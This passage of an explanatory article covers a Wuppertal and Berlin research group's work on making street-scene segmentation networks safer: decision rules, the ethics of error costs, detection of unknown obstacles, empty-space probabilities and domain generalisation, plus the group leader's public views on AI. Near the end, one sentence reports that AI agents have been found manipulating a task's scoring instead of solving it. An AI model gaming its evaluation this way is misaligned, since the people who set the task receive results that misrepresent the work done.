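MetaSeg can only check segments that the network has predicted. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no person segment to check. The pedestrian's pixels are part of a large road segment, which overlaps with the real road, so it correctly passes as real. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) reports a related problem in medical imaging, where uncertainty was a better guide to false lesions than to missed ones.

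The Wuppertal group tried to fix the problem in the step that turns probabilities into classes. Networks normally output the most probable class, and that probability depends partly on how common the class was in training. In a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 street images, the drivable surface covered more than a hundred times as many pixels as people. When an image is unclear, this imbalance makes the network more likely to output road.

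The maximum likelihood rule removes the effect. Bayes' theorem relates the probability p(k|x) of class k given the image x to p(x|k), which measures how typical the image is of that class:

p(x|k) = p(k|x) · p(x) / p(k)

Since p(x) is the same for every class, the class with the largest p(x|k) also has the largest p(k|x)/p(k). In practice, the rule divides each class's probability at a pixel by the share of training images that show that class at the same position. Suppose the network assigns a pixel 95 per cent for road and 5 per cent for person, and 40 per cent of the training images show road at that position while 1 per cent show a person. Road scores 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4 and person scores 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the output is "person".

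In *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Chan, Rottmann and colleagues tried the rule on 200 of the Volkswagen images. The network completely missed 17 per cent of the people, down from 36 per cent. But the number of segments it labelled as people rose from 289 to 857, although the images contained only 368, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable.

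### MetaFusion

The next step was to combine the two methods. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *MetaFusion*, used the maximum likelihood rule to find more people and meta classification to remove the false alarms:

1. Compute one segmentation with the most probable classes and another with the maximum likelihood rule.
2. Pick out the person segments in the second that touch no person segment in the first.
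3. Let a meta classifier judge each of these candidates.
4. Add those it accepts to the first segmentation and discard the rest.

The meta classifier used gradient boosting and 56 inputs, including the classes of the pixels around the candidate. The most informative input was whether the candidate bordered on a bicycle, which makes sense because a person-shaped patch above a bicycle is probably a cyclist. The team counted false and overlooked person segments in the Cityscapes validation images:

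| Network and rule | False alarms | Overlooked | Extra false alarms per additional find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobilenetV2, most probable class | 865 | 839 | – |
| MobilenetV2, maximum likelihood | 4,885 | 476 | 11.1 |
| MobilenetV2, MetaFusion | 1,606 | 553 | 2.6 |
| Xception65, most probable class | 774 | 679 | – |
| Xception65, maximum likelihood | 3,003 | 421 | 8.6 |
| Xception65, MetaFusion | 1,272 | 508 | 2.9 |

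With the weaker network, MetaFusion kept 286 of the 363 additional finds and removed most of the extra false alarms. It also did better than a milder version of the maximum likelihood rule, which overlooked slightly more segments (571) and still produced 1,988 false alarms. But MetaFusion still missed two thirds of the segments that the weaker network had overlooked. It can recover a person only if the network assigned that person a noticeable probability.

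Later work from the same circle addressed this limit by adding depth information. Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, estimated the distance of each pixel from the camera and trained a separate network to find road users from these distances alone. A pedestrian stands out from the road in depth even if the clothing or the street looks unfamiliar. The method added any road users that this network found and the ordinary one had missed. It dropped the maximum likelihood rule but again used a meta classifier to remove false alarms.

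### Costs and the default rule

MetaFusion accepts two or three false alarms to find one more person, and nothing in the mathematics says whether that is a good bargain. Gottschalk's group took up the question with Radin Dardashti, a philosopher of science at Wuppertal. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules in Semantic Segmentation*, assigned a cost c(k′, k) to every confusion, where k′ is the predicted class and k the true one. The rule is then to output the class k′ with the lowest expected cost:

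Σ c(k′, k) p(k|x), summed over all classes k

Both earlier rules are special cases. If every confusion has a cost of 1, the sum is 1 − p(k′|x), which is smallest for the most probable class. If the cost of missing a class is 1 divided by its frequency, the result is the maximum likelihood rule.

The paper compares three sets of costs. The "robotistic" setting is the default, in which all confusions cost the same. The "altruistic" setting gives priority to everyone in traffic and to pedestrians above all, and the "egoistic" setting considers only the passenger. For the pixel with 95 per cent road and 5 per cent person, they work out as follows:

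| Setting | Cost of taking a person for road | Cost of taking road for a person | Expected cost of "road" | Expected cost of "person" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotistic | 1 | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | road |
| Egoistic | 10 | 10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | road |
| Altruistic | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | person |

The output changes to "person" once the penalty for overlooking a person is more than 19 times the penalty for a false alarm. In the egoistic setting, overlooking a solid object such as a building carries the highest penalty, because this could injure the passenger.

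In the part of the image where the road usually is, DeepLabv3+ with the default setting found 95.0 per cent of the pixels that showed people, and 89.9 per cent of the pixels it labelled "person" were correct. With the altruistic costs, it found 99.8 per cent of the person pixels, but only 41.1 per cent of the pixels it labelled "person" were correct. With the egoistic costs, it found only 70.1 per cent of the person pixels.

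Chan and colleagues concluded that choosing the rule that turns a network's output probabilities into classes is an ethical decision. Different rules lead to different numbers of overlooked people, so in the long run, choosing one means weighing human lives against other aims, such as avoiding unnecessary braking. A developer who keeps the default rule also makes this choice, by treating an overlooked pedestrian as no worse than a falsely detected one. The paper does not recommend how much weight to give each kind of error.

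### How well the argument holds up

Someone still has to choose how to weigh the errors even though a car also has radar and other sensors, and later software combines their data with the camera's before it plans a route. If the perception system passes on only the label "road", all later software loses the 5 per cent chance of a person. If it passes on the probabilities, a later module needs a threshold for braking, and any threshold implies how many times worse it is to miss a person than to brake needlessly. Other sensors can make the choice less important, provided they do not fail in the same situations as the camera. The 2019 paper leaves the effect on these later stages open, so its figures for pixels are weak evidence about accidents.

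A more serious difficulty is that penalties for each misclassified pixel are a crude measure of harm. The default rule mostly missed small parts of people who were half hidden behind cars or corners, and a car that misses only such a small part will usually still stop. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm by sorting missed pedestrians according to how hidden they were and how relevant to safety, using the braking distance at 30 km/h.

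The formula also assumes that a predicted probability of 5 per cent means one chance in twenty, but neural networks are often overconfident. If a network gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.01 per cent, even the altruistic costs will not change the output. More accurate probabilities would help, but someone would still have to set the costs.

In *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022), the group asked 520 members of the public to rate how bad various confusions would be, on a scale from 1 (as bad as mistaking a car for a bus) to 1,000,000. Their answers were far from the default, which treats all confusions as equally bad, and this supports the claim that the default is not neutral. When a network used the average of their ratings, it found 94.3 per cent of the person pixels instead of 91.8, but the share of its "person" labels that were correct fell from 88.2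 to 85.5 per cent.

The survey also showed how hard it is to predict the effect of such costs. Roughly half of the participants answered as passengers and the rest as other road users. The road users rated mistaking a person for road about six times as severe as the passengers did. Yet the network found slightly fewer person pixels with the road users' costs (93.7 per cent) than with the passengers' (94.6 per cent). Only the ratios between costs affect the output, and the road users had also given higher costs to mistakes in the other direction. Chan and colleagues did not recommend using either set of costs in a car.

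## Unfamiliar objects, the Berlin research and his public statements

MetaFusion can recover an overlooked pedestrian because "person" is one of the network's classes. A crate on the road belongs to none of these classes, so the network misclassifies it whichever decision rule the developers choose. While still in Wuppertal, Gottschalk's group began working on such out-of-distribution objects, which are of a kind absent from the training data.

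### Why a fixed list of classes fails

For each pixel, a segmentation network first computes a score z for every class. The scores can be any numbers, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

f_j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k), summed over all classes k

Only the differences between the scores affect the result. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for road, car and person give road a probability of 98 per cent. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same probability, although such low scores suggest that none of the three classes fits.

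Training adds to the problem because every labelled pixel belongs to a listed class. The training error shrinks as the predicted probability of that class approaches 1, and there are no examples for which every class is wrong. Adding classes would take a great deal of labelled data, and the list would still not cover everything that can lie on a road.

### Training for high entropy

In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk kept the list of classes and trained the network to spread its probabilities evenly across them when an object belongs to none of them. They measured the spread with MetaSeg's entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

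For street images, they kept the usual loss, −log f_y, where y is the correct class. For images of unknown objects, they used a second loss:

ℓ_out = −(1/q) Σ log f_j, summed over all q classes

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two. With 19 classes, ℓ_out is lowest, at log 19 ≈ 2.94, when every class has a probability of 1/19. If one class has 95 per cent and the others share the rest evenly, ℓ_out is 5.58 and the entropy is 0.12. Lowering this loss therefore raises the entropy.

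Nobody can collect images of every unknown object, so the team used stand-ins from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They removed all pictures showing things that Cityscapes has classes for, such as people and cars, which left 46,751 images. They retrained a DeepLabv3+ network, previously trained on Cityscapes, for four rounds. Each round combined the 2,975 Cityscapes training images with 297 random COCO images, so the network processed at most 1,188 different stand-ins.

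After retraining, the method flags every pixel whose entropy reaches a threshold t. Connected flagged pixels count as one suspected object.

### The test on lost cargo

The main test used LostAndFound, a dataset whose 1,203 test images show streets with small obstacles on the road. Unknown objects make up only 0.7 per cent of the pixels, so a method that flagged nothing would classify more than 99 per cent of them correctly. Chan and colleagues therefore reported the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the method flags. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 0.007.

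Retraining raised the AUPRC from 0.46 to 0.76. When set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown pixels, the original network also flagged 35 per cent of the familiar ones, while the retrained network flagged 9 per cent. The average IoU on the ordinary Cityscapes classes fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. For a weaker network, the AUPRC rose less, from 0.36 to 0.51, and the average IoU fell more, from 0.80 to 0.76.

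To remove false alarms, the team added a meta classifier that judges each suspected object by its entropy, size and shape. The table gives the errors for each combination at its best threshold, leaving out thresholds so low that they noticeably harm the ordinary segmentation:

| | False alarms | Overlooked objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Original network with meta classifier | 412 | 302 | 714 |
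| Retrained network | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Retrained network with meta classifier | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Chan and colleagues emphasised the drop from 1,242 errors to 598, a reduction of 52 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the meta classifier, which cuts the total to 714 without any retraining. Retraining removes another 122 false alarms but leaves the number of overlooked objects almost unchanged. The team fitted the meta classifier to LostAndFound itself, leaving out only the segment being classified, which gave it an advantage it would not have on the road. It would probably do worse with other kinds of debris.

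### How the method compares today

The 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues compares 25 results on a harder benchmark, with 388 unknown objects in 327 images, some taken at night or in snow. The entropy method came twelfth with an AUPRC of 85.1 per cent. The best method, RbA ("rejected by all"), reached 95.1 per cent. RbA uses a network that makes a roughly separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so all the classes can get low values at once. But the version in the survey has about 200 million parameters, too many for real-time use in a car.

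The training idea has performed better than twelfth place suggests. Shoeb and colleagues also applied it to a newer network built on the image model DINOv2. On a refined version of LostAndFound, the AUPRC rose from 36.9 to 85.4 per cent, slightly above the best published result in their comparison, while IoU on the familiar classes fell by about two percentage points.

High entropy is ambiguous, however, because the object may be unknown or may be a familiar one that is half hidden. Retraining makes unknown objects stand out more, but Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still unknown once the training has included similar ones. For example, the LostAndFound test includes dogs, and the COCO stand-ins included cats. There has been little research on how the choice of stand-ins affects the results.

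The benchmarks are also easier than real driving. They count only what lies on the road and exclude predicted patches of fewer than 50 pixels, though a patch that small could be a distant piece of debris. A developer has to choose the threshold without labelled examples of the objects the car will encounter.

### The probability that a road is empty

To plan a route, a vehicle needs the probability that the road ahead is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) presents a network that computes this probability for any region of an image. The Berlin group's method uses the Poisson process, which Gottschalk had also used in his research on turbines.

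Ordinary networks are badly suited to the task. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives a confidence for each box, but none for the space between the boxes. A segmentation network treats pixels as independent, so the probability that a region is all road is the product of the pixel probabilities. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9 per cent probability of being road, the product is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The true probability is usually much higher, because predictions for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

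Riedlinger and colleagues treat the centres of objects as a random scatter of points. Their network computes an intensity λ(ξ) for every point ξ of the image. Its integral over a region A is the expected number of centres there, and the probability that there are none is

P(no centre in A) = exp(−∫_A λ(ξ) dξ)

The probability that a turbine part has no crack has the same form. If the expected number of centres is 0.02, the region is free of them with a probability of 98 per cent. The training loss for the intensity is

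∫ λ(ξ) dξ − Σ log λ(ξ_i)

where the integral covers the whole image and the sum runs over the true centres ξ_i. The first term penalises intensity everywhere, and the second rewards it where there really is an object. The network also predicts each object's width, height and class, which makes it possible to compute the probability that no object's box reaches into A.

The team placed random test boxes in Cityscapes images and compared the predicted probability that a box was empty with how often the boxes were empty. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, the average gap, called the calibration error, was 0.003 with a DeepLabv3+ network, compared with 0.22 for ordinary segmentation with DeepLabv3+.

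The figure of 0.003 is less impressive than it looks. In a Cityscapes image with 20 road users, a random box of this size has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a centre, so a method that always answered "99 per cent empty" would also have a tiny error. A box without a centre may also still be filled by part of a bus. When Riedlinger and colleagues counted a test box as empty only if no object's box overlapped it, the error rose to 0.084, or 0.074 with the newer network SegFormer. Ordinary segmentation with SegFormer had an error of 0.059 for regions that had to be all road. The criteria differ, but these figures show no clear advantage for the new method.

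"Empty" also means containing none of the object types labelled in the training images, which in Cityscapes are people and vehicles. The network has no examples that would teach it to count a crate as an obstacle.

### Familiar objects on unfamiliar streets

A perception system can also fail on familiar objects if the weather, the light or the place is new. To address this, the group turned to vision-language models such as CLIP, which have two networks, called encoders, that turn images and texts into lists of numbers. Training on pictures and captions from the internet adjusts both encoders until a picture and its own caption have similar lists and mismatched pairs have different ones. A caption may contain the word "bicycle" whether the photograph shows sun or snow, which helps explain why these lists, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026),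 depend less on the look of a particular setting.

Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues (2023), in *Strong but simple*, applied this to street scenes with VLTSeg. They kept the trained image encoder, dropped the text encoder and added a new decoder that assigns classes to pixels. They then trained the whole network on labelled images from the video game GTA5 and tested it on four sets of real street images. The result depended heavily on how the encoder had been trained beforehand:

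| Earlier training of the encoder | Average IoU on real streets |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs with class labels) | 48.0% |
| DeiT3 (images without captions) | 53.7% |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 54.9% |
| EVA-02-CLIP (images and captions) | 63.1% |

VLTSeg uses EVA-02-CLIP and gains 15 percentage points over ImageNet pre-training, but it is unclear how much of this is due to language. CLIP, which learned from captions, beat DeiT3 by only 1.2 points. EVA-02-CLIP also learned from captions but beat CLIP by 8.2 points, which Hümmer and colleagues attribute to a better architecture, more data and an earlier round of training in which the network had to fill in hidden parts of images.

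Later results also leave the role of language open. In the 2025 survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, which Gottschalk wrote with Manuel Schwonberg, the best method builds on DINOv2, which learned from images alone. It reaches 68.3 per cent on three of the four datasets, compared with 63.2 for VLTSeg. Hümmer and colleagues had left DINOv2 out of their comparison because its developers used Cityscapes to select its training images, which could give it an unfair advantage.

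VLTSeg also did well in bad conditions. After training on Cityscapes, it reached an IoU of 77.9 per cent on ACDC, a set of street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. An earlier method had reached 69.6 per cent, even though it had adapted to ACDC using unlabelled images from the set. VLTSeg also took first place on the Cityscapes leaderboard with 86.4 per cent. But its encoder has 304 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the usual encoder in earlier work, and Hümmer and colleagues say that it is not directly usable in real time. VLTSeg also doesn't solve the problem of the crate, because it still has the same 19 classes.

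### Searching for earlier encounters

The text encoder that VLTSeg discards is useful for objects without a class. Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, used both halves of CLIP to search recorded drives. Suppose a self-driving car hits a dog, which is not a Cityscapes class. Investigators would want to see earlier encounters with dogs, and there may be millions of hours of video. The search works in four steps:

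1. RbA flags unfamiliar objects, and a meta classifier and a mask of the road remove false alarms.
2. A tracker links each object from frame to frame and drops any that appear in fewer than ten frames.
3. CLIP encodes a cropped picture of the object from every frame, as well as the user's query, such as "dog".
4. The program compares the query with each picture and returns the whole sequence if at least one picture is similar enough.

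Tracking helps because a distant dog is only a small blur. Once a close-up matches the query, the program also returns the earlier frames.

The team tested the search on two sets of real recordings, with 20 and 44 sequences, using object names as queries. The AUPRC was 52 per cent on the first set and 59 per cent on the second. Without the meta classifier, it fell to 24 and 33 per cent. With the 2020 entropy method instead of RbA, it was 38 and 26 per cent. The entropy method had been slightly better than RbA at picking out unknown pixels on the second set, so a good pixel score does not guarantee a useful search. The search also cannot return an obstacle that the first step missed.

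Recorded drives show only what has already happened, whereas Gottschalk's MATH+ project with Gabriele Steidl aims to generate hypothetical street scenes.

### What he has said about AI

In his interview with the University of Wuppertal on 10 April 2019, Gottschalk said that AI was not a replica of human intelligence. He thought much of the fear of AI came from this claimed similarity, which he called "more of a marketing gimmick than a reality". He said "I don't need it" about Sophia, a humanoid robot that imitates facial expressions and holds simple conversations.

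Gottschalk did not expect machines to seize power. He said that world domination requires a very strong will and that AI had nothing like intention or will "at the moment". It still worked toward goals set by humans, so the question was which humans set them. He was more interested in who owns the technology and the opportunities it creates. He also thought society had to decide whether it wanted certain uses at all, such as care robots or predictions of students' academic success.

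The remark about obedience looks less convincing now, because developers have since found AI agents that manipulate the scoring of a task instead of solving it. People still set the task, but the agents do not do what those people wanted.

Gottschalk's main worry in 2019 was that using AI where safety is at stake would be problematic unless researchers could identify its faults and the limits of its usability more precisely. This worry did not depend on whether AI has a will, since a network that labels a pedestrian as road is dangerous even without any intent.

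He was fairly optimistic about cars. He said that in five to ten years he might be able to take a nap on the motorway from Bochum to Wuppertal, under defined and controlled circumstances. That would be between April 2024 and April 2029. The law was an obstacle as well as the technology. A 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act let drivers turn their attention from the road while an automated system was driving, but they had to stay alert enough to take over. Napping would require a car that could drive without a person ready to intervene.

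In the MATH+ profile, which is undated but lists a paper from 2024, Gottschalk prefers the term "automated" to "autonomous" driving. He explains that autonomy in the Greek sense implies freedom and sovereignty, and an algorithm that acts automatically has neither. He expects automated cars to help elderly people get around and to reduce the number of cars, because people could order one by app instead of keeping their own. But cheaper transport could lead to many more small trips and more crowded streets.

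The profile also reports that he supports critical testing and expanding the areas of use gradually. His group's results are a good argument for both. When Hümmer and colleagues trained VLTSeg on Cityscapes, its IoU was 85.0 per cent on the Cityscapes validation images and 73.3 per cent on those from ACDC. A car that has passed its tests on dry roads in daylight would need new tests before driving in snow.
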